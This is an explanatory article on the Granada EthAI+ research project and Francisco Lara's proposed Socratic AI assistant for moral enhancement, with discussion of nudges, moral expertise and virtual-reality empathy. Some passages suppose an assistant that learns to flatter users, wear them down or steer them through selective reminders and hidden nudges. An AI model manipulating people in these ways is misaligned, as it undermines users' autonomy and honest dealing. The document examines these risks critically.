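# David Rodríguez-Arias, the EthAI+ project and AI ethics at the University of Granada

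## Who led EthAI+, and how Rodríguez-Arias is connected to it

EthAI+ was a publicly funded Spanish research project in moral philosophy at the University of Granada. From 2020 to 2023, it studied whether artificial intelligence could help people reason better about right and wrong. Francisco Lara, a professor of moral philosophy, led it. David Rodríguez-Arias, a professor of bioethics in the same department, is not on either of the two team lists the university has published. His writing on AI concerns fairness in healthcare, and he did much of it with Jon Rueda, a philosopher who was a member of EthAI+.

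### The grant and the team

The project, also called EthAI+3, had the full title "Digital ethics. Moral enhancement through an interactive use of artificial intelligence" and the grant number PID2019-104943RB-I00. It received 23,776 euros for the three years from 1 June 2020 to 1 June 2023, according to the University of Granada's *Genetic Technologies in Assisted Human Reproduction*, a department web page named after a different grant that also covers this one. That is under 8,000 euros a year, which would pay for meetings and travel but hardly for a team of programmers. Spain's State Research Agency funded the project, according to *Jon Rueda Etxebarria* (2021), a profile of Rueda by FiloLab, the university's "unit of excellence" for philosophy.

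Lara led EthAI+ as its principal investigator. The department lists a research team of Lara, Miguel Moreno, Alberto Fernández, Blanca Rodríguez López and César González. It also lists a larger "work team" that included Jan Deckers of Newcastle University, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza, Rueda, Olga Campos, Koji Tachibana, Pablo de Lora, Angus Robson, Paloma García and Ignacio del Valle. The University of Granada's list on the project website leaves out Campos and del Valle and includes Pablo García Barranquero.

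### Why the team turned from biotechnology to AI

Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to improve people's moral judgement, motivation or conduct, such as teaching schoolchildren to consider other people's interests. Moral bioenhancement attempts this by acting on the body or brain, for example by giving someone the hormone oxytocin in the hope of making them more empathetic. Lara's argument depends on autonomy, which means governing one's actions by values one has reflected on and accepts as one's own. For example, someone acts autonomously if they think through the arguments about eating animals, decide to stop, and keep to that decision at a friend's barbecue.

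Before EthAI+, Lara's group ran BIOethAI+, a project that set out to combine biological and computer technologies. According to the project's page on the University of Granada website, drugs and devices can already make people more empathetic or less aggressive, but their effects vary with the person and the situation and sometimes backfire. The team thought computers might make up for this by improving what people know and how they deliberate. By the time of EthAI+, the team had given up on the biological half.

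Lara (2021) sets out the reasons in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*. He does not rely on the philosopher John Harris's familiar objection to moral bioenhancement, that people whose biology inclines them to do right lose the "freedom to fall". He accepts the reply from Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who imagine a "God Machine", a computer that lets people act freely except where they would cause great harm or injustice. People under the machine have fewer options, but on this view they still act freely, much as someone too decent to consider cruelty is as free as someone tempted by it.

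Lara worries about how the change comes about. In his view, autonomy requires people to identify with their values after some rational consideration, and to have the resolve and self-control to act on them. An intervention that works directly on the nervous system bypasses that reasoning, even if the person has consented to it. An adult in cognitive therapy can notice the changes as they happen and quit, or accept some and refuse others, but a person who takes a pill to become more altruistic doesn't have that opportunity.

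He also argues that people can absorb gradual change into their life story, but a sudden change in character may leave them feeling like strangers to themselves. As evidence, he cites studies of patients who struggled to come to terms with the results of deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes alter brain activity. Some became depressed. Doctors use the technique to treat illness, so the studies bear on moral bioenhancement only by analogy, though the analogy has some merit.

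Lara considers two obvious replies. The first is that a well-designed intervention might support autonomy. Savulescu and Persson describe a hypothetical pill that helps a selfish person see others more clearly but leaves the deliberating to them. Lara answers that this would require a fine-tuning of the emotions that nobody will achieve soon, and that cruder methods might remove the anger that a grave injustice ought to provoke. The second reply is that the gain in everyone's well-being could outweigh some loss of autonomy. Lara declines to judge this reply and asks instead whether AI could bring the same gains without the loss. This is a reasonable approach, but it does not refute the case for bioenhancement if the AI turns out not to work.

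The team stated its conclusion more categorically on the EthAI+ website, saying that no biological intervention could properly improve people morally "without an active and autonomous role for the moral agent". The qualification matters because if a drug did leave the person an active role, the objection in principle would no longer apply and only the practical one would remain. The conclusion is also slightly surprising from this team, since Savulescu is one of the best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement.

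AI appealed to Lara because it did not have to act directly on people's motives. It could still do harm if people just obeyed it, and the team distanced itself from proposals in which the machine makes the moral decisions. The project's stated aim was to study whether it was operationally and ethically feasible to build a "Socratic" assistant, which helps its user through dialogue and leaves the decision to them.

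### Lara's other projects, and the books

EthAI+ was one of a series of grants. Lara's list of projects and publications, the University of Granada's *As a researcher*, goes back to a 2004–2007 project on utilitarianism and includes one on the ethics and politics of biomedical human enhancement from 2013 to 2016. The first project with AI in its title was BIOethAI+ (FFI2016-79000-P), which ran from 30 December 2016 to 29 December 2019 with 23,670 euros in funding, according to the University of Granada's *Inteligencia artificial y biotecnología de mejora moral*. The University of Granada's *Currículum Vitae Miguel Moreno Muñoz* lists 27,000 euros and dates about three months earlier. Savulescu, Monasterio, Rodríguez López, Moreno and several others served on both BIOethAI+ and EthAI+.

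This continuity affects what should be credited to EthAI+. Lara and Deckers published their proposal for a Socratic assistant in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2020, and the University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology of Moral Enhancement* lists that article among the results of BIOethAI+. The department also lists it with the EthAI+ grant. So the idea appears to have come out of the earlier project and been developed in EthAI+. Lara's 2021 article belongs to this second stage.

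A sister project, SocrAI3, ran alongside EthAI+ and dealt with the ethics of a virtual Socratic assistant. It received more funding than EthAI+, with 45,000 euros from a regional programme of the Andalusian government and the European Regional Development Fund. It ran from 2020 to 2023 according to the University of Granada's *Proyectos*, though Lara's list gives 2021 as the start. Lara also led SocrAI3, with Moreno and Jorge Casillas Barranquero on the research team.

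AutAI (2023 to 2026) followed. It studies human autonomy in relation to recommender systems (software that suggests what to watch or buy next), social robots and virtual reality. The project's website, the University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*, lists Lara and Rodríguez López as joint principal investigators. Savulescu, Deckers, Monasterio and Rueda stayed on, and the newcomers include the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh.

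Two edited books came out of this work. Lara and Savulescu edited *Más (que) humanos* ("More (than) human"; Tecnos, 2021), which introduces Spanish-speaking readers to the ethics of human enhancement. Its topics include oxytocin, gene editing with CRISPR, neurofeedback, and the use of AI in moral decisions, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *More (than) Human*. Several EthAI+ members wrote chapters, and Lara and Deckers contributed a Spanish account of their assistant. Lara and Deckers also edited the second book, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Springer, 2023), which is broader and has chapters on autonomous weapons, care robots, virtual assistants and the moral status of AI. The team lists it under AutAI, although it appeared in the year one grant ended and the next began.

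The events are also split between EthAI+ and AutAI. On 15 and 16 March 2021, EthAI+ helped organise an online workshop on the ethics, law and policy of human enhancement technologies with the EXTEND project and the GITME group. Monasterio spoke there on neurotechnology and AI, and Rodríguez López on the line between treating people and enhancing them. The second Ibero-American Seminar on Technological Ethics, held in Granada from 22 to 24 May 2024, was an AutAI event. Talks there covered opaque algorithms, robot teachers and large language models.

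### Rodríguez-Arias's own field

Rodríguez-Arias works mainly on death and organ donation. He is full professor of bioethics, vice-director of FiloLab and director of the Cátedra Youngner, a chair in empirical bioethics, according to his biography, *David Rodriguez-Arias*. He also holds an adjunct post at Case Western Reserve University in the United States. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Salamanca, on brain death and organ transplants, and earned a second doctorate, in medical ethics, in Paris.

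He leads INEDyTO, a research group whose name abbreviates the Spanish for "research into the ethics of organ donation and transplantation". The first INEDyTO grant (FFI2017-88913-P) ran from January 2018 to January 2021, according to his CV in the files of FECYT (2020), Spain's foundation for science and technology. The second, INEDyTO II (PID2020-118729RB-I00), started in 2022 and covers end-of-life practices more generally, according to FiloLab. One result is a critical glossary of 39 terms such as euthanasia, futility and terminal sedation. *Bioética y clarificación terminológica* (Espericueta, Ortega Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which Rodríguez-Arias co-wrote, describes it. More than 40 people from philosophy, law, the health sciences and other fields worked on the glossary, because patients and doctors often use these words to mean different things.

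Rodríguez-Arias also studies consent to donation. Some countries presume that everyone is a donor unless they have refused (an opt-out system), while others count only those who have said yes. He told the University of Granada that neither system can consistently respect people who disagree with the default. In the title of an earlier article, from 2016, he and Myfanwy Morgan asked whether an opt-out system "nudges" people towards donation in a way that respects liberty or manipulates them. A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding options or much altering their incentives. Lara raises the same worry about manipulation when the nudge comes from a computer.

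AI is a smaller part of his output. The department's current list of research interests, *Grupos y líneas de investigación*, includes "Technological ethics: ethics of AI" under Lara but nothing on AI under Rodríguez-Arias. Alongside his papers on death and donation, however, the University of Granada lists one on bias in the AI systems that governments and hospitals used during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another on what Spanish rehabilitation professionals think of brain–computer interfaces, which link brain activity to a computer.

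### Where his work meets the project

The most general link between Lara and Rodríguez-Arias is that they belong to the same department and both work within FiloLab. This makes contact between them likely, but the same is true of most philosophers in the department.

Rodríguez-Arias and members of EthAI+ took part in a conference in Granada on 5 and 6 October 2020, four months after the project began. He headed the scientific committee and Rueda coordinated the organisation. In the programme of the *International Workshop on Controversies and Polarization on Disruptive Technologies* (2020), Rodríguez-Arias chairs a panel on brain–computer interfaces, and three people listed on the EthAI+ website give talks: Moreno on gene editing, Monasterio on how laypeople think about machines, and García Barranquero on transhumanism during the pandemic. The organisers credit funding from grant AC15/00085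 rather than EthAI+, and FECYT's copy of Rodríguez-Arias's CV lists him as principal investigator of the project with that number, INTERFACES.

Rueda is the closest link between Rodríguez-Arias and EthAI+. In 2020 he and Rodríguez-Arias published an article with two colleagues on public trust in the rules hospitals use to ration care. They also co-wrote *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022), a paper on whether hospitals may use AI that nobody can explain to decide who gets scarce treatment. The University of Granada lists two 2021 talks on this research among the activities of EthAI+, one at an online workshop in April and one at Leibniz University Hannover in October. Both entries are credited to "Rueda, J. et al." and do not name Rodríguez-Arias.

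Judging by its funding credits, *"Just" accuracy?* is better described as INEDyTO work with an EthAI+ member as first author than as a product of EthAI+. The university's repository, which files the paper under Rueda Etxebarria (2022), lists a BBVA Foundation project on bias in COVID-19 algorithms, a La Caixa Foundation fellowship, three State Research Agency grants and the university's support for open access. Two of the three agency grants are INEDyTO and INEDyTO II, which Rodríguez-Arias leads. The EthAI+ grant is not listed, whereas *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?*, a critical note on *Más (que) humanos*, credits EthAI+ and SocrAI3 alongside a La Caixa fellowship with the same reference number.

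Some of the younger researchers also work with both groups. Gonzalo Díaz Cobacho, a co-author of the INEDyTO glossary, is on the AutAI work team. He and María Victoria Martínez López, another co-author of the glossary, co-wrote the chapter on care robots in Lara and Deckers's book with Monasterio and Rodríguez López.

One source gives Rodríguez-Arias a formal role in AutAI, unlike in EthAI+. FiloLab's profile of Rueda, updated in July 2024, lists Lara as AutAI's principal investigator and, after the grant number, "Coordinator: David Rodríguez-Arias". AutAI's website lists Lara and Rodríguez López as the project's leaders and does not include Rodríguez-Arias on the team.

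## The Socratic assistant: an AI that questions its user

Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed an AI that would improve people's moral reasoning by questioning them. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, appeared online in 2019 and in a 2020 issue of *Neuroethics*. In 2021 Lara expanded the design and named it SocrAI. In both articles, the case for the assistant consists largely of objections to other ways of using AI to make people more moral, so it depends partly on how good those objections are.

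### Leaving the decision to a machine

Lara and Deckers use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for leaving moral decisions entirely to a machine, which people then obey. A brain implant might control their behaviour directly, or the authorities might punish anyone who disobeyed. The proposal is attractive because fatigue and favouritism don't affect a machine's decisions. Lara and Deckers raise five objections to it.

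They begin by noting that philosophers have not settled on one moral theory, so any machine would give orders that some people think wrong. They think offering a utilitarian machine to some users and a Kantian one to others would make this worse, because people who had handed over their decisions could never reach agreement. Polling the public doesn't settle the disagreement either. In MIT's Moral Machine experiment, over two million people answered questions about what a driverless car should do in a dilemma, and their answers varied significantly between cultures.

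The design could also be faulty, because programmers make mistakes and circuits fail. A defender could reply that a morally superior machine would correct its own errors. This reply leads Lara and Deckers to their third and most ambitious objection, that no machine is a moral agent.

Lara and Deckers illustrate this with Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday and thinks this is fine. Stranded on an island, he finds some mussels and cooks them. A computer could reach the same verdict by consistency (Geoff approves of other people eating mussels, so he must approve of doing it himself), but only if someone had programmed it to value consistency. Suppose the animals only look like mussels and belong to an unknown species. Geoff decides to cook them too, but if one of them said "cook me" as he was about to drop it into boiling water, he might be touched and stop. Lara and Deckers expect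 a computer to go on treating the animals as mussels, because it relies on parameters fixed in advance and lacks emotional sensitivity.

This argument combines two claims. The first, that a computer could not notice the morally important fact, is no longer plausible. A current language model would very probably object to boiling a talking animal, even though nobody has given it a rule about talking shellfish. The second, that moral judgement requires feeling, may be true, but it concerns whether the machine is a moral agent, not whether its advice is good. Geoff would still spare the animal if he followed correct advice from an unfeeling machine. Lara and Deckers's own proposal also depends on the first claim being false, since their assistant has to notice what matters in order to ask about it.

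Their fourth objection is that obeying a machine would end moral progress. A machine built in the nineteenth century might have preserved that century's views on slavery and the role of women. This objection also assumes that machines can only imitate existing judgements.

The last objection, that exhaustive enhancement would be the death of morality, is stronger because it does not depend on any limit of computers. People who cannot tell right from wrong would be obeying the machine on blind faith, and those who can would lose the skill through lack of practice, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Someone who cares mainly about the victims of wrongdoing might still think exhaustive enhancement worthwhile.

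### Nudges and advisers

Lara groups the alternatives to his assistant into three models and judges each by its effect on autonomy. He ranks machines that make the decision for the person lowest, because the person's reasons for behaving well then always come from outside.

His second model uses nudges, which steer people without forbidding any option. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it makes apples easier to see than unhealthy food. Lara does not object to nudges that make people stop and think, such as a suggestion to wait before acting. He approves of a proposal by the philosopher Michał Klincewicz for robots that would encourage Stoic habits, such as not worrying about what one cannot control.

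He objects to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular moral view. His example is a companion robot, suggested by Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, that would foster attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. The user remains free to resist, but the method bypasses their reasoning. AI makes this more worrying because software can learn each user's habits and keep adjusting what it shows them in ways they cannot see. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging".

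The remaining model is an adviser that works from the user's own values. Savulescu, who was on the EthAI+ team, helped devise two versions. In the one he proposed with Hannah Maslen, users rank values from a list and the software recommends what to do. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes the other. That adviser would tell someone who cares about the environment which bin will get a cup recycled, and find out which eggs are really free range for someone who cares about animals but doesn't have time to check.

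Lara objects that users learn very little from this. They don't have to understand how the advice follows from their values, so if the software stopped working, they would be no better at making decisions than before. They might also become less likely to question those values, since a seemingly reliable computer had based its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen themselves said that their system might encourage deference.

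This is a fair criticism, but the contrast is less sharp than Lara makes it. Giubilini and Savulescu say that their adviser could also ask users what they think appropriate in different situations and suggest criteria to them. They expect this to help users develop morally. And for many decisions, such as one about a paper cup, most people want only a recommendation, not a Socratic dialogue.

### What the assistant does

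The user of the Socratic assistant starts by proposing an answer to a moral problem. The assistant replies with questions and relevant information, and the user defends the answer or revises it. The user has "the first and the final word". Lara models the assistant on the Socrates of Plato's *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping other people give birth to their own ideas.

Lara and Deckers cite older teaching software as a precedent. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and asked the user at intervals whether to grant his request.

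An invented example shows how the four designs differ. Ana once employed her nephew for a summer, and he was often late. He has now applied for a warehouse job, and Ana's sister wants her to write him a reference.

- **A machine that decides** would write an honest reference and send it.
- **A machine that nudges** might open the form at the question about punctuality, next to a photograph of the people who would have to cover for him.
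- **An adviser** would take into account that Ana ranks family loyalty above candour, and recommend a warm letter that doesn't mention the lateness.
- **The Socratic assistant** would ask Ana what she thinks she should do.

Suppose Ana answers that she will call him punctual, because families look after each other. The assistant could then use any of the six functions in the 2019 article, or the seventh, empathy, which Lara added in 2021.

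| Function | What the assistant does | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical support | Checks the facts behind the judgement | Asks whether she has any evidence that he has become more punctual |
| Conceptual clarity | Points out vague or ambiguous words | Asks whether "looking after" him means getting him this job or helping him keep one |
| Logic | Points out fallacies and contradictions | Asks whether she would accept a false reference from another applicant's aunt |
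| Ethical plausibility | Explains the main ethical theories, and says when a view departs from common sense or the law | Tells her how a utilitarian and a Kantian might see it, and that most people disapprove of false references |
| Personal limitations | Uses sensors to detect tiredness, hunger, noise and so on | Tells her that she has slept badly and could decide tomorrow |
| Empathy | Uses virtual reality to show another person's perspective | Lets her experience a shift as the colleague who covers for him |
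| Carrying out the decision | Suggests how to act on it | Helps her word the letter, or explain to her sister why she won't write one |

Ana might write an honest letter, decline to write one, or call him punctual anyway. The assistant would not stop her.

Lara calls the software a "hybrid" because programmers would supply the standards of good reasoning and the system would learn from experience how to apply them in conversation. He suggested IBM's Project Debater, which builds arguments from large databases, and OpenAI's GPT-3 as possible foundations. He also calls SocrAI an "artificial moral agent", meaning only that it could assess a user's answers without human supervision. It would not be conscious or have free will.

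Lara sees little danger in letting the system learn its own methods, because it would be used to elicit better arguments, not to recommend actions. This seems to underestimate the risk. A system that learns how to get people to change their arguments could learn to flatter them or wear them down, which would threaten their autonomy in much the same way as the nudges he rejects. He acknowledges that Project Debater and GPT-3 would need significant adaptation, since they are meant to be convincing.

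Neither article reports a working system or a trial. An interviewee in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* said, after the release of ChatGPT, that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara.

### Is it neutral?

Lara wants the assistant to take no side on "substantive" values, meaning views about what is right or good. It would apply only "procedural" standards, which concern how people reason. He draws partly on *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016), where Schaefer and Savulescu ask what makes people more likely to reach correct moral judgements, without assuming which judgements are correct. Their answers include logic, clear concepts, factual knowledge, openness to changing one's mind, and empathy.

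Schaefer and Savulescu give the example of someone who believes that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that a favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that this politician should not be punished. The person must give up one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. Logical consistency is about as neutral as a standard can be, but they accept that their approach may also need a few minimal moral commitments, for instance about which considerations are clearly irrelevant.

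The Socratic assistant needs more than a few. Lara and Deckers want it to challenge users who justify one action by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons whatever the consequences. It would ask them for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. A utilitarian can easily provide one, but someone who agrees with the philosopher W. D. Ross that there are several basic duties, and no master rule for ranking them, cannot do so and would not see this as a mistake.

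The assistant would also tell users when their values are uncommon. It would have regularly told early opponents of slavery this. That is a problem for Lara and Deckers, who reject exhaustive enhancement partly because they think it obstructs moral progress.

Lara adds in a footnote that SocrAI should point out when a mistake comes from an "excessively materialistic and self-centred outlook". He also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal perspective that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Ana might reply that she owes her nephew more than she owes a stranger, and that the question about another applicant's aunt assumes she doesn't. The assistant would then be taking a side in a moral disagreement, though many philosophers would agree with it.

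Lara considers the opposite worry, that a neutral assistant would only make people better at defending what they already believe. He replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail the tests of consistency, clarity and factual accuracy. He is probably right, but a clear-headed and well-informed egoist could pass all three, and only the requirement of impartiality would exclude them. It is more accurate to say the assistant has relatively few moral commitments and lets the user argue with them. That is still an improvement on programs such as JEREMY, which applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to every case.

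### Would better reasoning change behaviour?

Ana might conclude that she should be honest and then lose her nerve when her sister calls. Lara and Deckers concede that AI cannot directly correct weakness of will or strong emotions that work against morality, but they reply that good arguments can change what people feel and want. They expect people to be more attached to conclusions they reach themselves. They also expect people to trust a computer more readily than a human adviser, because people know that humans have failings of logic and will.

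The point about reaching one's own conclusions is plausible, though they don't test it. The point about trust fits badly with the rest of their case. They criticise Savulescu's advisers because people who trust a reliable machine may stop questioning their values, but they rely on the same trust to make their own assistant persuasive.

The people who would use the assistant are probably those who need it least. Lara admits that having one's beliefs taken apart is often unpleasant, and that some of the people Socrates questioned made excuses and left. He concludes that the assistant will appeal only to people who already share, to some extent, Socrates's view that the unexamined life is not worth living.

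### The human alternative

A trained philosopher could ask the same questions, so Lara compares SocrAI with a human teacher who uses the same method.

He first considered teaching skills. The software could process more information than a human, faster and without tiring, and could monitor whether the user was in a fit state to decide. In 2021 he thought humans were better at conversation because virtual assistants were slow and missed nuances. Language models have since removed most of that human advantage. He expected the assistant to be expensive at first and then get cheaper, as mobile phones did, perhaps with public subsidies. It would also be available at any hour and in many languages.

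He then argues that software would be more neutral because it lacks the biased emotions that humans have evolved. This argument is less convincing, because a system that learns from human writing can pick up human biases from it. Finally, he expects the software to motivate people more, because they would find it more reliable and predictable than a teacher and because it could use virtual reality.

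These advantages depend on some precautions. Lara wants the assistant to train only intellectual abilities, and users should be able to pause the conversation and ask where its information comes from. The assistant should not look like a person or an animal, because people become attached to robots that do. It also should not imitate users' emotions or attitudes, since this could make them dependent on it or easier for a malicious designer to manipulate. The warning against imitation reverses Lara's earlier suggestion, made with Deckers, that an assistant with a "personality" like the user's would gain more trust.

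Users might find such a machine cold. Lara replies that people got used to talking on the telephone and shopping online, and that violent, irritable or shy people might find a machine easier to deal with than a teacher.

### Virtual reality and empathy

Lara wants SocrAI to train "cognitive" empathy, the ability to imagine what someone else thinks and feels. It does not include a desire to help them, which he thinks would compromise the assistant's neutrality.

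In *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, Rueda and Lara (2020) review the evidence that virtual reality can increase empathy. They doubt the popular idea that it is an "empathy machine", a phrase the filmmaker Chris Milk used to promote 360-degree films such as *Clouds Over Sidra*, about a Syrian girl in a refugee camp. In most of the studies they discuss, watching such a film in a headset produced little or no more empathy than watching it on an ordinary screen.

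They have more hope for "embodiment", in which the user sees, in place of their own body, a virtual one that moves as they do. In one experiment, men who had committed domestic violence took the place of a woman while a male character verbally abused her. Afterwards they were better at recognising emotions in faces. In another, people who had experienced simulated colour blindness spent twice as long helping colour-blind people as those who had only imagined it. An eight-week study on homelessness found that embodiment improved attitudes more than traditional exercises did, but participants reported similar levels of empathy either way.

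Some studies found that giving light-skinned people a dark-skinned virtual body reduced their implicit racial bias, in one case for at least a week. But bias rose in an experiment with a simulated job interview, perhaps because the setting was stressful and competitive. Rueda and Lara also acknowledge that empathy may not explain the results. People may instead become less biased towards those who resemble their new image of themselves.

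They therefore recommend a "reason-guided empathy" with three conditions. Designers should direct it at people the user finds it hard to empathise with, when there are good moral reasons to do so. Designers should use it only where empathy helps, which rules out encouraging a judge to empathise with the defendant she is about to sentence. And it should accompany other measures, such as the group therapy that the violent men were attending.

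The philosopher Erick Ramirez and colleagues objected that these simulations are deceptive, because nobody can experience what it is like to be someone else. In *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone" but for "Being in Someone Else's Shoes"*, Lara and Rueda (2021) agree that this is impossible, but say the aim is for users to imagine how they themselves would feel in the other person's situation.

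People may assume others are more like them than they are. Lara and Rueda suggest limiting the simulations to simple, common experiences, giving users information about the people represented, and telling users beforehand that they will not learn exactly what it is like to be one of those people. These measures answer the charge of deception but also make the promised benefit more modest.

Ramirez and colleagues would prefer simulations in which the user watches as a sympathetic bystander. Lara and Rueda think embodiment would do more to change behaviour, because it is very likely to produce compassion and a willingness to help. That is a good reason to use embodiment with violent men, but it is harder to reconcile with SocrAI, which Lara had described as neutral in an article two months earlier. He also warned there that charities' use of virtual reality to increase compassion often endangers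 the user's autonomy.

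## Asking an AI for moral advice: later arguments and experiments

Since Lara designed SocrAI, chatbots have become able to discuss a moral problem for as long as the user likes, and researchers have begun to measure how these conversations affect people. Their experiments are relevant to claims that the Granada philosophers have defended mainly by argument.

### Can software be a moral expert?

In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue that SocrAI would count as a moral expert and that people would have good reasons to consult it. Under the definition they adopt, a moral expert knows what people ought to do, or can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons to do. The second condition matters most here because SocrAI leaves the decision to the user. They credit both EthAI+ and SocrAI3 in the article.

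Some philosophers doubt that moral experts exist. One objection is that expertise needs objective facts and morality has none. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that this assumes what it sets out to prove, and that people accept experts in economics and genetic counselling, where good judgement depends partly on values. They answer the objection that moral philosophers disagree by saying that philosophers with different theories often reach the same conclusion, and that people consult a second doctor when they need to. They add that having a conscience does not make everyone equally good at using it. They respond to the objection that people ought to decide for themselves by arguing that choosing an adviser is itself a decision.

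They argue that people have reason to seek advice when their usual rules conflict, when the situation is new, or when they are too personally involved to trust their own judgement. The last reason applies to Ana, who is wondering whether to call her unpunctual nephew punctual.

Moral experts have no licence, so Ana would have to judge them by their record. She could ask how often an adviser has been right, or whether people who took the advice now lead better lives. Rodríguez-López and Rueda describe someone whose immediate reactions are bad, but who comes to agree with a friend's reactions a couple of days later. This gives him good reason to trust the friend. They even think people may act on advice they don't understand, if the matter is urgent and they have good reasons to trust the adviser.

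This is a sensible account of trusting a friend, but it is hard to apply to SocrAI, which gives no verdicts and so has no record of correct ones. Rodríguez-López and Rueda say that users could not defer to it anyway, because it never tells them "you should do X". That seems to overlook what users can infer from its questions. If the assistant asks Ana three times about the other applicants, she will gather which answer would end the questioning.

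They also dismiss the worry that people who rely on advice become "moral cripples", calling it an empirical claim without data. It did lack data, but so did the claim that SocrAI would improve anyone's reasoning. Rueda was more cautious when he spoke to Nautilus in January 2023. He said dependence on such systems could erode people's moral abilities, and that children need more protection because they are still developing their autonomy.

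### Nudging people to think

Lara had objected to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts. In 2023 he and Rodríguez-López asked whether SocrAI could use "Socratic nudges" without manipulating anyone.

Lara and Rodríguez-López distinguish nudges by how they work. Some trigger a mental shortcut, like well-placed apples in a cafeteria. Others use a shortcut to get people's attention, like the sticker of a fly in a urinal that makes men watch where they aim. A third kind supplies information or a reminder. Lara and Rodríguez-López consider a nudge manipulative if it serves aims that aren't the person's own, works covertly, or is hard to resist. They don't require that users understand the algorithm, only that an alert user could work out what the nudge is for.

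On this test, SocrAI would be allowed to point out that a source is credible, or show a traffic light when the user is too tired to think. It could also remind users that they have contradicted themselves, which works partly because people like to seem consistent. It would not be allowed to word its questions to steer users towards doubt, because they would notice too late, if at all. This applies even though raising doubt is much of the point of Socratic dialogue. Lara and Rodríguez-López also rule out virtual reality that overwhelms people with emotion.

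Nudging someone to reflect can avoid the objection that nudges bypass reason, but the nudges that avoid it most clearly are hardly nudges. For example, if the assistant reminds Ana that she complained about favouritism last week, it gives her a reason to think again, as a friend might.

It is less clear that attention-getting nudges prompt reflection. Lara and Rodríguez-López first use road markings that make drivers feel they are speeding as an example of a nudge that prompts reflection. Later they use a very similar example to illustrate manipulation, because the driver brakes before noticing anything.

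Their test would also miss selective reminders. Suppose the assistant reminds Ana of her past statements whenever she leans towards helping her nephew, and stays silent when she leans towards candour. Each reminder is true, open and easy to ignore, but together they push her in one direction. To catch this, the test would have to apply to whole conversations.

Lara and Rodríguez-López also propose nudges to motivate users, such as telling them that they are making progress or doing better than other people. These nudges appeal to pride more than to reason. They concede that some users would find the nudges hard to resist, and that designers would first need to study the user's psychology. That would mean collecting the kind of data that makes personalised manipulation possible.

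### Is it safer than a drug?

Rueda criticised some of his colleagues in *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?*, his critical note on the book *Más (que) humanos*. In his chapter, Monasterio presents automation as inevitable, arguing that problems such as pandemics and climate change have become too complex to manage without machines. Rueda replies that there are alternatives, and that offering automation as the solution to the problems of automation is circular. He also says that defenders of moral enhancement by AI have largely ignored AI's own biases and errors, though he credits Lara with later acknowledging that programmers make mistakes.

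Rueda also dislikes Monasterio's term "moral AI", which sounds like a machine that behaves well. He prefers "AI for ethics", which would include systems that help a hospital or a government make better decisions, even if they don't make anyone a better person. For example, software could process surveys of people's moral attitudes to inform public policy, though not to dictate it.

In *De la biomejora moral a la IA para la mejora moral*, Neira Castro (2024) argues for SocrAI by comparing it with moral bioenhancement. He wrote the article during a master's placement with the SocrAI3 project. He points to a paradox in Savulescu and Persson's argument. If people are morally unfit to handle dangerous technologies, they are also unfit to handle mass bioenhancement. For example, the gene-editing tools that might make people kinder could also make it easier to engineer a deadly virus.

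He thinks AI does better on three criteria:

- **Reversibility:** developers can switch the assistant off if it proves harmful.
- **Progressive implementation:** they can start with a simple version and add functions as they establish that it is safe.
- **Scalability:** the assistant can spread to many users and take in new technology, and what one person learns from it can benefit others.

These are advantages over a drug in the water supply, one of the possibilities he discusses. But switching off the software would not undo its effects on people who had already used it. Scale also helps only if the assistant is good, since any bias in a popular assistant would reach all its users. Neira Castro suggests that other AI systems could audit the assistant for bias, though they might share the bias.

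He also answers three problems that Monasterio had raised. An assistant that questions people's values does not need to match each user's values, so moral diversity is less of a problem. It does not promote a particular decision, which reduces the risk of manipulation. And because users do the thinking themselves, their moral skills should improve.

The first answer has a drawback. Neira Castro says that SocrAI would still need to fit a "common morality", such as human rights or the Golden Rule, which is a reasonable requirement but also a moral position. He also suggests discounts or tax cuts for people who use such assistants, which would put pressure on their autonomy. He acknowledges a version of this worry in a footnote.

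### Objections from outside Granada

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, like the idea of a Socratic assistant but think it leaves out how people improve, which is by arguing with others who hold definite views, in person and through books. They therefore propose several AI mentors, each with the outlook of a tradition such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotelian ethics. Ana could take her problem to the Stoic and then to the Aristotelian.

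Lara and Rodríguez-López criticised Klincewicz's Stoic robot mentors on the grounds that Stoicism is one contested view of the good life and might make people calmer without improving their decisions. This criticism is weaker against a panel of mentors, but a panel lets users go to the mentor who agrees with them.

Volkman and Gabriels do agree with Lara that a neutral assistant doesn't necessarily entrench bad values. They believe clearer thinking can still help anyone who is at least on the way to moral improvement.

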